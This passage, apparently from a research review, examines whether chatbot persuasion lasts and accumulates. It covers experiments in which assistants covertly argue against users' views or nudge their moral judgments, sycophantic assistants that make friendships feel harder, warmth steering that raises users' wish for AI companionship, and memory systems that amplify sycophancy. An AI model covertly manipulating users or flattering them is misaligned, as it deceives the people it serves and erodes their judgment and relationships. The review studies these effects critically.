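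How long persuasion lasts may also depend on how the chatbot argues. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, describes conversations with GPT-3.5 about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. Most attitude changes lasted a week. After seven weeks, only the conversations built on stories still had an effect, although some change remained at eighteen weeks when all types of argument were combined. People with vivid memories of the conversation had changed more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference.

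Some effects haven't faded after two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that their own views might be wrong, and the gain was as large after 14 days as on the first day.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on people's moral judgments lasted two weeks and seemed to grow. Fifty-three people rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot that quietly argued for leniency if their rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about neutral topics. Harsh ratings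 of the discussed acts fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight afterwards and 6.81 two weeks later. Among the 26 people in the analysis who had rated at least one discussed act leniently, those ratings rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67.

The further change during the two weeks was too small to distinguish from chance in either direction. Harsh ratings of the undiscussed acts also fell in that time, as extreme first answers tend to, and they fell by more than ratings of the discussed acts. The gap between the two therefore narrowed, whereas a growing influence would have widened it. Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured judgments of particular acts. Someone who becomes more relaxed about one manager's relative may still care just as much about fairness, so this isn't evidence of a change in values.

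### The ceiling on a weekly push

These follow-ups allow a rough calculation. Let s be the push from each week's conversation and d the share of the accumulated effect that fades in a week. Just after the nth conversation, the total effect is

s(1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) / d

As the weeks go by, this approaches s/d. At that ceiling, a week's fading removes exactly what the next conversation adds. With a push of one point a week, the totals are:

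| Share that fades each week | After eight weeks | After one year | After three years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 16% | 4.7 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.25 |
| 4% | 7.0 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 25 |
| 0% | 8.0 | 52.0 | off the scale | none |

The two middle rates come from experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preliminary test in which a chatbot encouraged a favourable view of social media. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), and 0.101 remained three weeks later, a loss of about 16% a week. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over roughly ten months, a loss of about 4% a week.

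The rates may differ because the topics and people were different. Persuasion could also fade quickly at first and more slowly later. If the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured had shrunk by 16% every week, almost none of it would have been left after ten months.

Total persuasion has a ceiling only if each shift in opinion eventually fades completely. Suppose instead that 14% of each shift is permanent, roughly the share that survived in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. Weekly shifts of one point would then leave at least 7 points after a year and 22 after three, and the total would keep rising. A single follow-up at ten months can't show whether the remaining effect is permanent or fading slowly. The totals would be similar in either case after three years and very different after ten, though both projections go well beyond the data.

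The ceiling s/d is the same as the loop model's final shift, αg/c, where s is the weekly push αg and d, the rate of fading, is the anchor c. Attitudes in these experiments returned faster than in the loop model's examples, which used anchors of 2% and 0.5% a week. With an anchor of 4% and the same tilt and susceptibility as before, Nora's final shift would be 2.5 points instead of 5 or 20. This is some reason to expect less drift than the earlier table suggested. However, the people in these experiments went back to the same friends and the same news after a short chat, and Nora has less to pull her back if her friends have stopped calling.

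The formula also assumes that the fiftieth conversation changes a user's preferences as much as the first, which Cacioppo and Petty's results give us reason to doubt. To check this, researchers could randomly assign people to one, four or sixteen conversations and keep measuring their preferences after the last one. Comparing the groups would show whether later conversations have less effect, and the follow-up measurements would show how fast the total effect fades and whether some of it lasts.

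### What happens over weeks of conversation

The studies that do repeat the conversations have other designs, and some can't distinguish an effect that levels off from no effect. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 3,080 conversations. Each of 770 Italian adults talked to the same AI model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topic was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they still held to their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

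*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same project's data. Convictions were largely stable, and people who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so. Self-reported opinion change varied more, and participants who trusted AI more tended to report more of it. People can evidently feel that a chatbot has influenced them while keeping their position.

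These stable ratings don't establish that four weeks of persuasion fail to add up, because participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation. If that conversation had caused all the change, the later ratings would still look stable. The study also had no comparison group that went without conversations. And the chatbots weren't simply trying to persuade. They were instructed to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and keep to the topic, while the website encouraged participants to challenge them. The project shows that most people's convictions hold steady through a month of debate with an AI, but it leaves open how an assistant that consistently favored one side would affect them.

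*Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study closer to Nora's situation. For 15 weekdays, 242 people in the Netherlands could get a recipe from a text-based virtual assistant. On the fifth, tenth and fifteenth days, it also recommended a drink from a little-known lemonade brand. Average attitudes to the brand rose from 4.55 to 4.76 and then 4.91 on a seven-point scale. Intention to buy, which is nearer to a preference, barely changed at first, from 4.04 to 4.07, and then rose to 4.30.

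These figures are what we would expect if small effects accumulated. But everyone received the recommendations, so nobody knows how the ratings would have changed without them. The questionnaires named the brand three times, and seeing the name repeatedly could have made people like it more. Ischen and colleagues also asked about two brands that the assistant never mentioned, which could have served as a check, but they analysed only the answers about the recommended one. Trust in the assistant stayed flat. People who trusted it more than they usually did on the tenth day tended to like the brand more on the fifteenth, but there was no such link between the fifth day and the tenth.

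Velez and colleagues' main experiment has the comparison groups that these studies lack. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For the first four weeks, it did not try to change their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For the next eight weeks, a hidden instruction made some participants' assistants argue against the participant's view of basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used the assistant without that instruction, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

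Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Estimates from the weekly surveys stayed close to zero, with no clear sign that the effect built up.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economics news and suggested topics to create openings. When it did come up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

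But more exposure didn't seem to increase persuasion. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Fading may explain part of this. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among participants who had an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous seven days. Participants' own behaviour determined who fell into these groups, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with most of each mention's effect wearing off within days. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the effect was so small.

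Nora's assistant wouldn't have to wait for a chance to persuade her, because she asks it what to do with a free evening and every answer is a suggestion. Participants in the hidden-persuasion group were also more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. That reaction would limit how hard a company could push. But it might not protect Nora, because the experiment mostly tested arguments against people's existing views, and users may not notice a bias toward what they already prefer.

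The effect of repeated help can also depend on the assistant being present. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who judged true and false information over four weeks. The chatbot kept correcting their false beliefs during conversations, and its influence may have grown. But when they judged items without it later in the same session, their accuracy fell by about 7.7 percentage points from one session to the next. Tiredness may explain some of the decline, but a month of corrections still didn't give them a lasting ability to spot falsehoods. An experimenter who takes the chatbot away would record that its influence didn't last, but people who use an assistant every day rarely have to do without it.

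### Help that isn't meant to persuade

Most of these chatbots argued for a position, whereas people usually go to an assistant for help. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether help alone changes which values people put first. In a single session, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas. One was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when your partner likes the city where you both live. After each dilemma, they filled in a questionnaire about their values.

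For the second dilemma, three-quarters of the participants first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the model to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommended a decision or argued for any value. The other participants read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma instead. Nobody had AI help with the third dilemma.

The conversations moved people towards what the researchers call personal focus, which means giving more weight to personal success and independence relative to tradition, security and concern for others. Compared with the readers, the shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, mostly because people put more weight on success and status. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction. By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared.

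The immediate shift was at least as large, in standard deviations, as the one from Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive conversation, although the two experiments measured different things. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may have contributed. But values don't normally change and change back within half an hour. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values active during a particular decision, which depend on the context. They also cite an older experiment in which a 30-minute exercise still had detectable effects on reported values four weeks later, but exercises of that kind are designed to change values.

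In the weekly calculation, a push that fades in minutes adds up to nothing, but it can still have lasting consequences if the person makes a decision before it fades. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which way participants' advice leaned, so we don't know whether the shift changed what they recommended. Suppose it can, and that Nora talked to her assistant before accepting the job that gets her up at six. For ten minutes she cared a little more about pay and promotion, and she said yes before closing the app. Her priorities were back to normal by lunchtime, but the early mornings went on for years and made her someone who stays in. If she would have turned the job down without that conversation, the change that seemed to come from the job was an induced shift.

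## Does regular use change how much people want the assistant?

Most changes in Nora's tastes, such as coming to prefer novels to gigs, wouldn't affect how often she talks to her assistant. But if she comes to want the assistant itself more, she will use it more, which gives it more chances to influence her and strengthen that desire.

How far this goes depends on how strongly use and wish feed each other. Suppose a friend moves away and Nora starts having one extra conversation a week with the assistant. Suppose too that each extra weekly conversation eventually makes her want k more. The first adds k, those add k², and so on, so the total increase is

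1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

Suppose each extra conversation a week leads to k more. One extra conversation then grows to a total of 1.25 if k is 0.2, and to 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total would keep growing until the user ran out of time in the day. These values are invented, and nobody has measured k.

Nora's other preferences could also shift further, because more frequent suggestions could raise her susceptibility in the loop model and fewer evenings with friends would weaken her anchor.

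For this feedback to work, using the assistant has to make people want to use it more, and that desire has to lead to more use. Researchers have mostly tested the first step.

### Confiding in an AI makes people want to do it again

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) reports a trial run with OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both for venting or talking about personal issues. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share who chose a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

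The change depended on what people had talked about, which the researchers assigned at random:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Preference for AI rose by 11.6 points among people who discussed personal matters and by 9.5 points among those who could talk about anything, but fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group. The trial had no group that went without AI, but the non-personal group partly makes up for that. If news about AI or the passing of a month had caused the increases, this group's preference should have risen too. Among people who could talk about anything, fewer than one in ten conversations were mainly about emotional support, so ordinary use with an occasional personal conversation may be enough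 to produce most of the effect.

The table shows that the personal group was already 11 points keener on AI than the non-personal group on the first day, which weakens this result. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred trials. The gap more likely arose because the researchers analysed only the 981 of 2,539 enrolled people who kept up with the conversations and surveys. People who dislike confiding in a chatbot may have dropped out faster when assigned to do it every day, and those who remained may have been easier to win over. The statistical comparison adjusts for people's initial preferences, but it can't adjust for how readily those preferences would change.

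A trial with much lower dropout supports the same conclusion. Its opening stage was the British companionship survey described earlier. Kirk and colleagues then randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal matters or government policy with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,820 reached the final session, and dropout didn't differ between the groups. At the end, participants rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, from 0 to 100. Those who had discussed personal matters gave ratings 7.5 points higher than those who had discussed policy, after adjustment for their initial answers.

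In a separate study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered the same question a month later. The topic of the session made no clear difference to their answers. So the wish for AI companionship seems to require repeated sessions. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, one open conversation shifted attitudes more than eight weeks of hidden persuasion did.

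### A partner people hadn't chosen

People often confide in an assistant that they opened for some other reason, so it matters whether the effect depends on wanting to talk to an AI. Shi and colleagues tested this in two experiments by asking people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. They then ignored the choice and assigned partners at random for a five-minute text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Both the AI and the human listeners were instructed to be supportive and empathetic.

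Only people who had asked for an AI enjoyed talking to it more than others enjoyed talking to a human. A language model rated the AI equally empathetic in the transcripts whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies.

People who had wanted a human but got an AI were more likely to choose an AI next time than those who had wanted a human and got one. The reverse held for people who had wanted an AI but got a human. Overall, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for their next emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

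Judging by what people wanted before the five-minute chat, most of this difference came from people who moved towards humans after talking to one. Of those who went on to talk to an AI, about 68% had already wanted one, and that share barely changed. Of those who went on to talk to a person, about 62% had wanted an AI, and that share fell to 45.5%. The comparison is rough because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger".

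Before the chat, people expected a human listener to be much more judgemental than an AI. Afterwards, they rated the listener as more non-judgemental than they had expected, by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. This suggests that the conversations Nora stops having with people could matter as much as the ones she has with the assistant. If she tells her friends nothing because she expects them to judge her, she can't find out that she was wrong. But that is an extrapolation from brief chats between strangers.

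### Liking it less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. A user might find her evening chats with the assistant duller than she did at first, yet miss them more when the app is down.

To see whether an AI model could have this effect, Kirk and colleagues varied how much a model acted like a friend. Language models represent text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another such list, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one distant. Adding the vector to the model's internal numbers made friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. They controlled the strength of the effect by multiplying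 the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. With positive multipliers, the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to drop it. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner, models that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

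The researchers measured liking by having participants rate how engaging and likeable the model was after each conversation. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. In the first session, people rated the warm models (positive doses) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (negative doses), on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones. Sadness, however, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm models. By the end, people who had used a warm model rated their chance of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher than people who had used a cold one.

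Liking and wanting therefore moved in opposite directions, but the evidence on wanting has weaknesses. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. People can be sad that a holiday is ending even if they had stopped enjoying it much, without having become more dependent on it. A more alarming result, that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, has the same problem. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by the direction of their trends, however slight, so a jump in the final week could have put someone in this group. They estimate that the warm models produced one additional case for every 23 people, compared with the cold models. The estimate was one in 11 for a warm model that discussed personal matters, compared with a cold one that discussed policy.

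The 5.8-point difference also doesn't show whether warm models made people want AI companionship more or cold models made them want it less.

Because people may exaggerate their feelings in surveys, the researchers also tested their behaviour. They told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately for the same pay. About 44% stayed to say goodbye, though some may have done so out of politeness. The odds were twice as high as in a separate study of people who had talked to the AI only once, but participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies. Warm and cold models didn't differ significantly on this test, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

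### The most appealing dose

Ratings of how engaging the model was, attachment to it, and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. An AI that claims to have had a childhood may put people off in a similar way.

The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same kind of friendliness. Newer models scored higher, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. The closest dose in the trial was 0.5. A company that tuned its model only for how much people enjoyed each conversation would probably end up near 0.5, where the wish for more was also strongest, even if it did not intend to create that wish.

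Raising the dose also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of doses. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

Half of the participants had a model with memory, which received summaries of their earlier conversations and instructions to use them. They rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the model without it. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, and it had few other effects. People with the memory version saw the AI as slightly more like a friend (3.0 points) and thought AI systems in general seemed more conscious (4.5 points).

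These null results count against the idea that people want an assistant because it remembers them. But the model had at most four weeks of short chats to remember, and the warm models gave people the impression of being remembered even when those models had no memory. Nora's assistant would have three years of information about her life, far more than this trial tested. The next section covers memory in more detail, including a five-day trial of personalisation.

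### Feeling understood, and what it does to friendships

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants that differed in how much they agreed with users. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI that supported their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal dilemmas. Many of the dilemmas involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that automatic agreement could do harm. All three versions used GPT-4o. Because the model tends to flatter by default, the researchers had to remove validating language from every reply of the neutral version in a second step.

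Each week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They were still more inclined to ask friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic AI group would have a smaller gap than one from the neutral group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

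The difference appeared early and then held steady, so the effect of flattery did not appear to build over the three weeks. The weekly question was about the participant's own chatbot, so comparison with the no-AI group can't show whether use itself affected advice-seeking. The trial therefore measures the added effect of flattery among people using an AI, while Shi and colleagues' trial comes closer to measuring the effect of use.

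Participants with the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent about as much time with other people as before, but seem to have enjoyed it slightly less. The lower satisfaction was statistically associated with how understood participants felt by the chatbot compared with the people in their lives. Those with the neutral AI felt clearly more understood by people, while those with the sycophantic AI felt almost equally understood by both.

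In a separate experiment with 592 people, one sycophantic conversation made participants expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. They also felt less need to keep talking about the problem. If Nora's assistant tells her she was right to snap at her sister, she may not call her sister to talk about it.

Most people seem to choose a sycophantic assistant when they can. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions unlabeled, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

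### Does the wish turn into years of use?

All of these trials lasted a month or less and mainly measured intentions. For longer-term evidence, we have to rely on a survey of people who were already using Character.AI, a site where users chat with invented characters. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 of its American users twice, about twelve months apart.

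People who used the site more intensively in the first survey also used it more intensively in the second, a year later. They also used chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves in the second survey. A difference of one standard deviation in earlier intensity was associated with a difference of 0.43 standard deviations in later intensity. Among people who started at the same intensity, those who had used the site mainly for companionship used it more intensively a year later. Zhang and colleagues describe the different kinds of engagement as reinforcing each other.

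But a link of this kind only shows that people kept their places relative to each other. Suppose three users spend 30, 60 and 120 minutes a day on the site, and a year later spend 20, 40 and 80. Early use predicts later use perfectly, yet everyone has cut down. Something like this may have happened on Character.AI. Average daily use was lower in the second survey, and people agreed less that time away from the chatbots left them feeling out of touch (the average fell from 3.54 to 2.72 out of 7). About a quarter of the people who answered the second survey had stopped using the site. If use steadily made most people want more of it, we would expect the averages to rise.

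Even these averages are uncertain, because only 439 of the 1,182 people answered the second survey. Most of the others, about 700 people, dropped out because they had left Prolific, the site through which the researchers had recruited them. But people who had used Character.AI most intensively were less likely to return, as were those with higher well-being. Average use could therefore have dropped simply because heavy users were missing. The results would exaggerate how long heavy use lasts if many of those users had also quit Character.AI, and would understate the problem if they had become more absorbed in it.

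Zhang and colleagues used a standard method, the Heckman correction, to reduce this bias. The method estimates each person's chance of returning based on their answers to the first survey, then uses that estimate to adjust the results. It can't account for people who didn't return for reasons the first survey didn't cover, such as a new relationship or a breakdown six months later.

The lack of randomisation is a more basic problem, which a perfect return rate wouldn't have fixed. Being housebound, for example, could lead someone to use Character.AI heavily in both years. Their early use would then predict their later use without causing it. Heavier users also spent less time with other people and had lower well-being, but the cause is unclear. Chatbots may have replaced time with friends, or users may have turned to chatbots because they were already alone. Zhang and colleagues asked about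 time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell which came first.

Selection could also explain another apparent change. Among the 331 people who still used the site, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Zhang and colleagues don't know how the people who left would have described theirs. The result fits a gradual drift from entertainment to companionship, but only among those who stayed.

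*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Chatting with Replika made no significant overall difference to people's loneliness or relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, but this perception wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. Ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends, so heavier use over years could still crowd them out.

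It is also unclear whether a stated wish for AI leads to more use. People can tell a researcher that they would turn to an AI and then not do so, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports rather than observed behavior.

If the wish does grow with use, it might attach to AI systems in general rather than to one product. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, they began to see it more as they saw their own companions. The study had no comparison group, so people might have warmed to any chatbot in that time. If the pattern is real, switching to a competitor might not return Nora's wish for an assistant to its original level.

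### A useful discovery or a changed want

When people want the assistant more after using it regularly, the innocent explanation is that they have learned what it does well. Nora, for example, may have always wanted someone to listen after a bad day and only discovered last month that the assistant is good at this. Her belief about the assistant would have changed, but not what she wants from a listener. The other explanation is that using the assistant has changed her preferences. She may now find it too much work to explain herself to a friend, which never used to bother her.

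If people are learning, their opinion of the assistant should improve along with their wish to use it, and both should level off once they know what it can do. If their wants are changing, the wish could keep growing while their opinion of the assistant stays flat or gets worse. The studies differ in how well they can separate the two:

| Study | People | Length | Main comparison | Change in the wish for AI |
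|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Personal or non-personal topics | Up 11.6 points with personal topics, down 1.2 with non-personal |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm or cold model | 5.8 points higher out of 100 with a warm model |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral AI | Gap with friends and family 0.37 points smaller out of 7 |
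| Zhang and colleagues | 439 of 1,182 | About 12 months | None at random | Heavier users stayed heavier, but average use was lower |

The effect sizes aren't directly comparable because the first row counts people who changed their answer, while the next two average everyone's position on a scale. Still, the largest difference comes from what people talk about. In Shi and colleagues' trial, the changes in the personal and non-personal groups differed by 12.8 points, or about one person in eight. Making the AI warmer or more flattering had modest effects.

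Learning explains the results of Shi and colleagues' five-minute experiments well. After talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support about a point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human then thought as highly of the AI as those who had chosen it did before the conversation. Five minutes is also very little time for someone's deeper wants to change.

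The 28-day trial fits either explanation. Only people who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT could learn how well it handles them, and most had something to learn, since 71% of all participants had never used a companion chatbot. It is harder for learning to explain why fewer people wanted a human. The share who ticked humans fell by ten percentage points in the personal group, even though people could tick both options, so learning that an AI listens well gave them no reason to stop ticking humans. Some may have ticked only their favourite, but others may have come to value human company less for this purpose.

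Kirk and colleagues' results are the hardest to explain as people discovering that the assistant was useful. People rated warm and cold models as equally helpful throughout the month, but the warm ones left them with a greater wish for AI companionship. They also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and the decline was steeper with the warm models. However, the trial can't rule out that users of the warm models learned that an AI can be decent company, since those models were more engaging than the cold ones even in the last session.

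People in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial may have formed a false belief about the sycophantic AI. They found it more helpful and felt that it understood them, and both feelings statistically accounted for part of their greater inclination to ask it for advice. But feeling understood was poor evidence that it did understand them, because it had instructions to support whatever they said and kept no memory of earlier conversations. If a mistaken belief made people want its advice more, telling them how the AI works might reduce that wish, which the researchers suggest studying. The lower satisfaction with friends is the closest any of these trials comes to showing that people's standards changed, since they saw others as often as before but rated the experience lower. The effect was small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory.

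The Character.AI survey can't choose between the explanations, because it can't establish that use changed anything.

Either explanation would have Nora using the assistant more, so both can start the feedback between using it and wanting it. Nora can discover only once that her assistant is a good listener, so k should then fall towards zero, whereas a change in what she wants from other people has no such natural end. The steady gap in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial looks more like a discovery. The rising sadness in Kirk and colleagues' trial looks more like a changing want, although this is less clear because so much of the rise came in the final week. Both explanations predict much the same increase in the first month, when all of the randomised trials took place.

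## Does an assistant that remembers its user influence the user more?

In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, an AI with memory affected people in nearly the same way as one without. The assistant's memory may therefore not be to blame for Nora's loop, even though the loop began with a stored note. To make sense of this, we need to know how memory changes an assistant's replies and how those replies change people.

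### How an assistant adapts to one person

A language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, don't normally change during a conversation, so the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Assistants get around this by adding text about the user to the prompt, which is everything the model reads before it replies. When Nora types "any ideas for tonight?", the model receives her question and a line such as "prefers quiet evenings".

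That line can get there in several ways. The simplest system keeps a list of facts that Nora asked it to remember or that the model selected on its own. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that current assistants usually add such memories at the start of each conversation.

A system can also run a background process that condenses old conversations into a description of the user and revises it as new ones arrive. With retrieval, the system keeps the old messages unchanged, searches them for passages related to the new request and copies those into the prompt. For Nora's question, it might retrieve what she said on one of those Fridays in January.

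Inferred profiles include things the user never said. A system might conclude from cancelled plans and late replies that Nora is introverted, and the model would then treat this guess like any other fact about her.

Finally, a developer can train a model on one person's feedback, which changes the model's parameters. Nora could read and delete a note, but not a change spread across millions of numbers. People may still like the results. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kirk and others in which users preferred models trained on users' preference data to models that only had personal information in the prompt.

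### What companies offer in late 2026

Saved facts, summaries and retrieval are all in wide use. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources as past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "Dreaming" has also built memories from old chats without users asking it to. OpenAI's *Silnější základ pro paměť ChatGPT* (2026), the Czech version of its announcement of a stronger memory system, reports that hundreds of millions of people have ChatGPT's memory.

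Claude saves individual topics during a conversation, and on paid plans it can search old chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that memory is on by default for individual users, but that Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user allows it.

Google's Gemini can draw on past chats, instructions and any Google apps the user chooses to connect. In Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, an employee describes how Gemini worked out a family's interests from their emails and photos, then suggested an overnight train journey and board games to play on the way. Gemini relied on an inferred profile, so nobody had to tell it that the family liked trains.

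Examples of assistants trained on one person's feedback are harder to find. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves on the setting that allows this, but this changes a model that everyone shares. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's memory documentation describes training a separate model for each user.

Companies are also getting better at making assistants act on what they remember. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences in OpenAI's own tests rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. This helps a vegetarian who wants recipes, but it also means that a mistaken note would shape more of the replies Nora gets.

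### Memory and flattery

A stored note can leave out information that would have corrected it. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with questions about science, medicine and morality that have accepted answers. For each question, they generated a conversation in which a user argued for a wrong answer and an assistant replied. They then showed a model either the whole conversation or only what a commercial memory system had kept from it, and asked the question. They measured sycophancy by how often a model that had answered correctly without the conversation or the stored memory switched to the user's wrong answer.

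| What GPT-5.2 saw before the question | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 memories, or about 47 tokens (words or parts of words). These misled the model far more than the full argument did, probably because the memory systems mostly extract the user's beliefs and lose the assistant's objections. When Bensal and colleagues made the assistant in the conversation more critical, the rate with Mem0 barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user also admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%.

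Something similar may have happened to Nora. She mentioned in January that work had worn her out, but the assistant stored her choice without that reason.

When the simulated user was right, the memories also helped the models correct between 72% and 87% of their wrong answers to moral questions. Memory therefore makes models follow the user's stored views more closely, whether or not those views are correct. The conversations were synthetic, though most raters found them at least partly realistic.

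Notes can also go out of date. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that a user has changed their mind. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash could read the full dialogue, it followed the outdated preference in 16% of cases. When it used one of seven memory systems instead, it did so in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the system. One system retrieved both the old and the new preference 99% of the time, but the smaller model paired with it answered correctly in only 24% of those cases. An assistant like this has a low tracking rate even though it has stored the new preference.

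Xiang and colleagues also tried reminding DeepSeek to use memory only when appropriate. This reduced some errors but lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points on tasks where the model should have used its memory.

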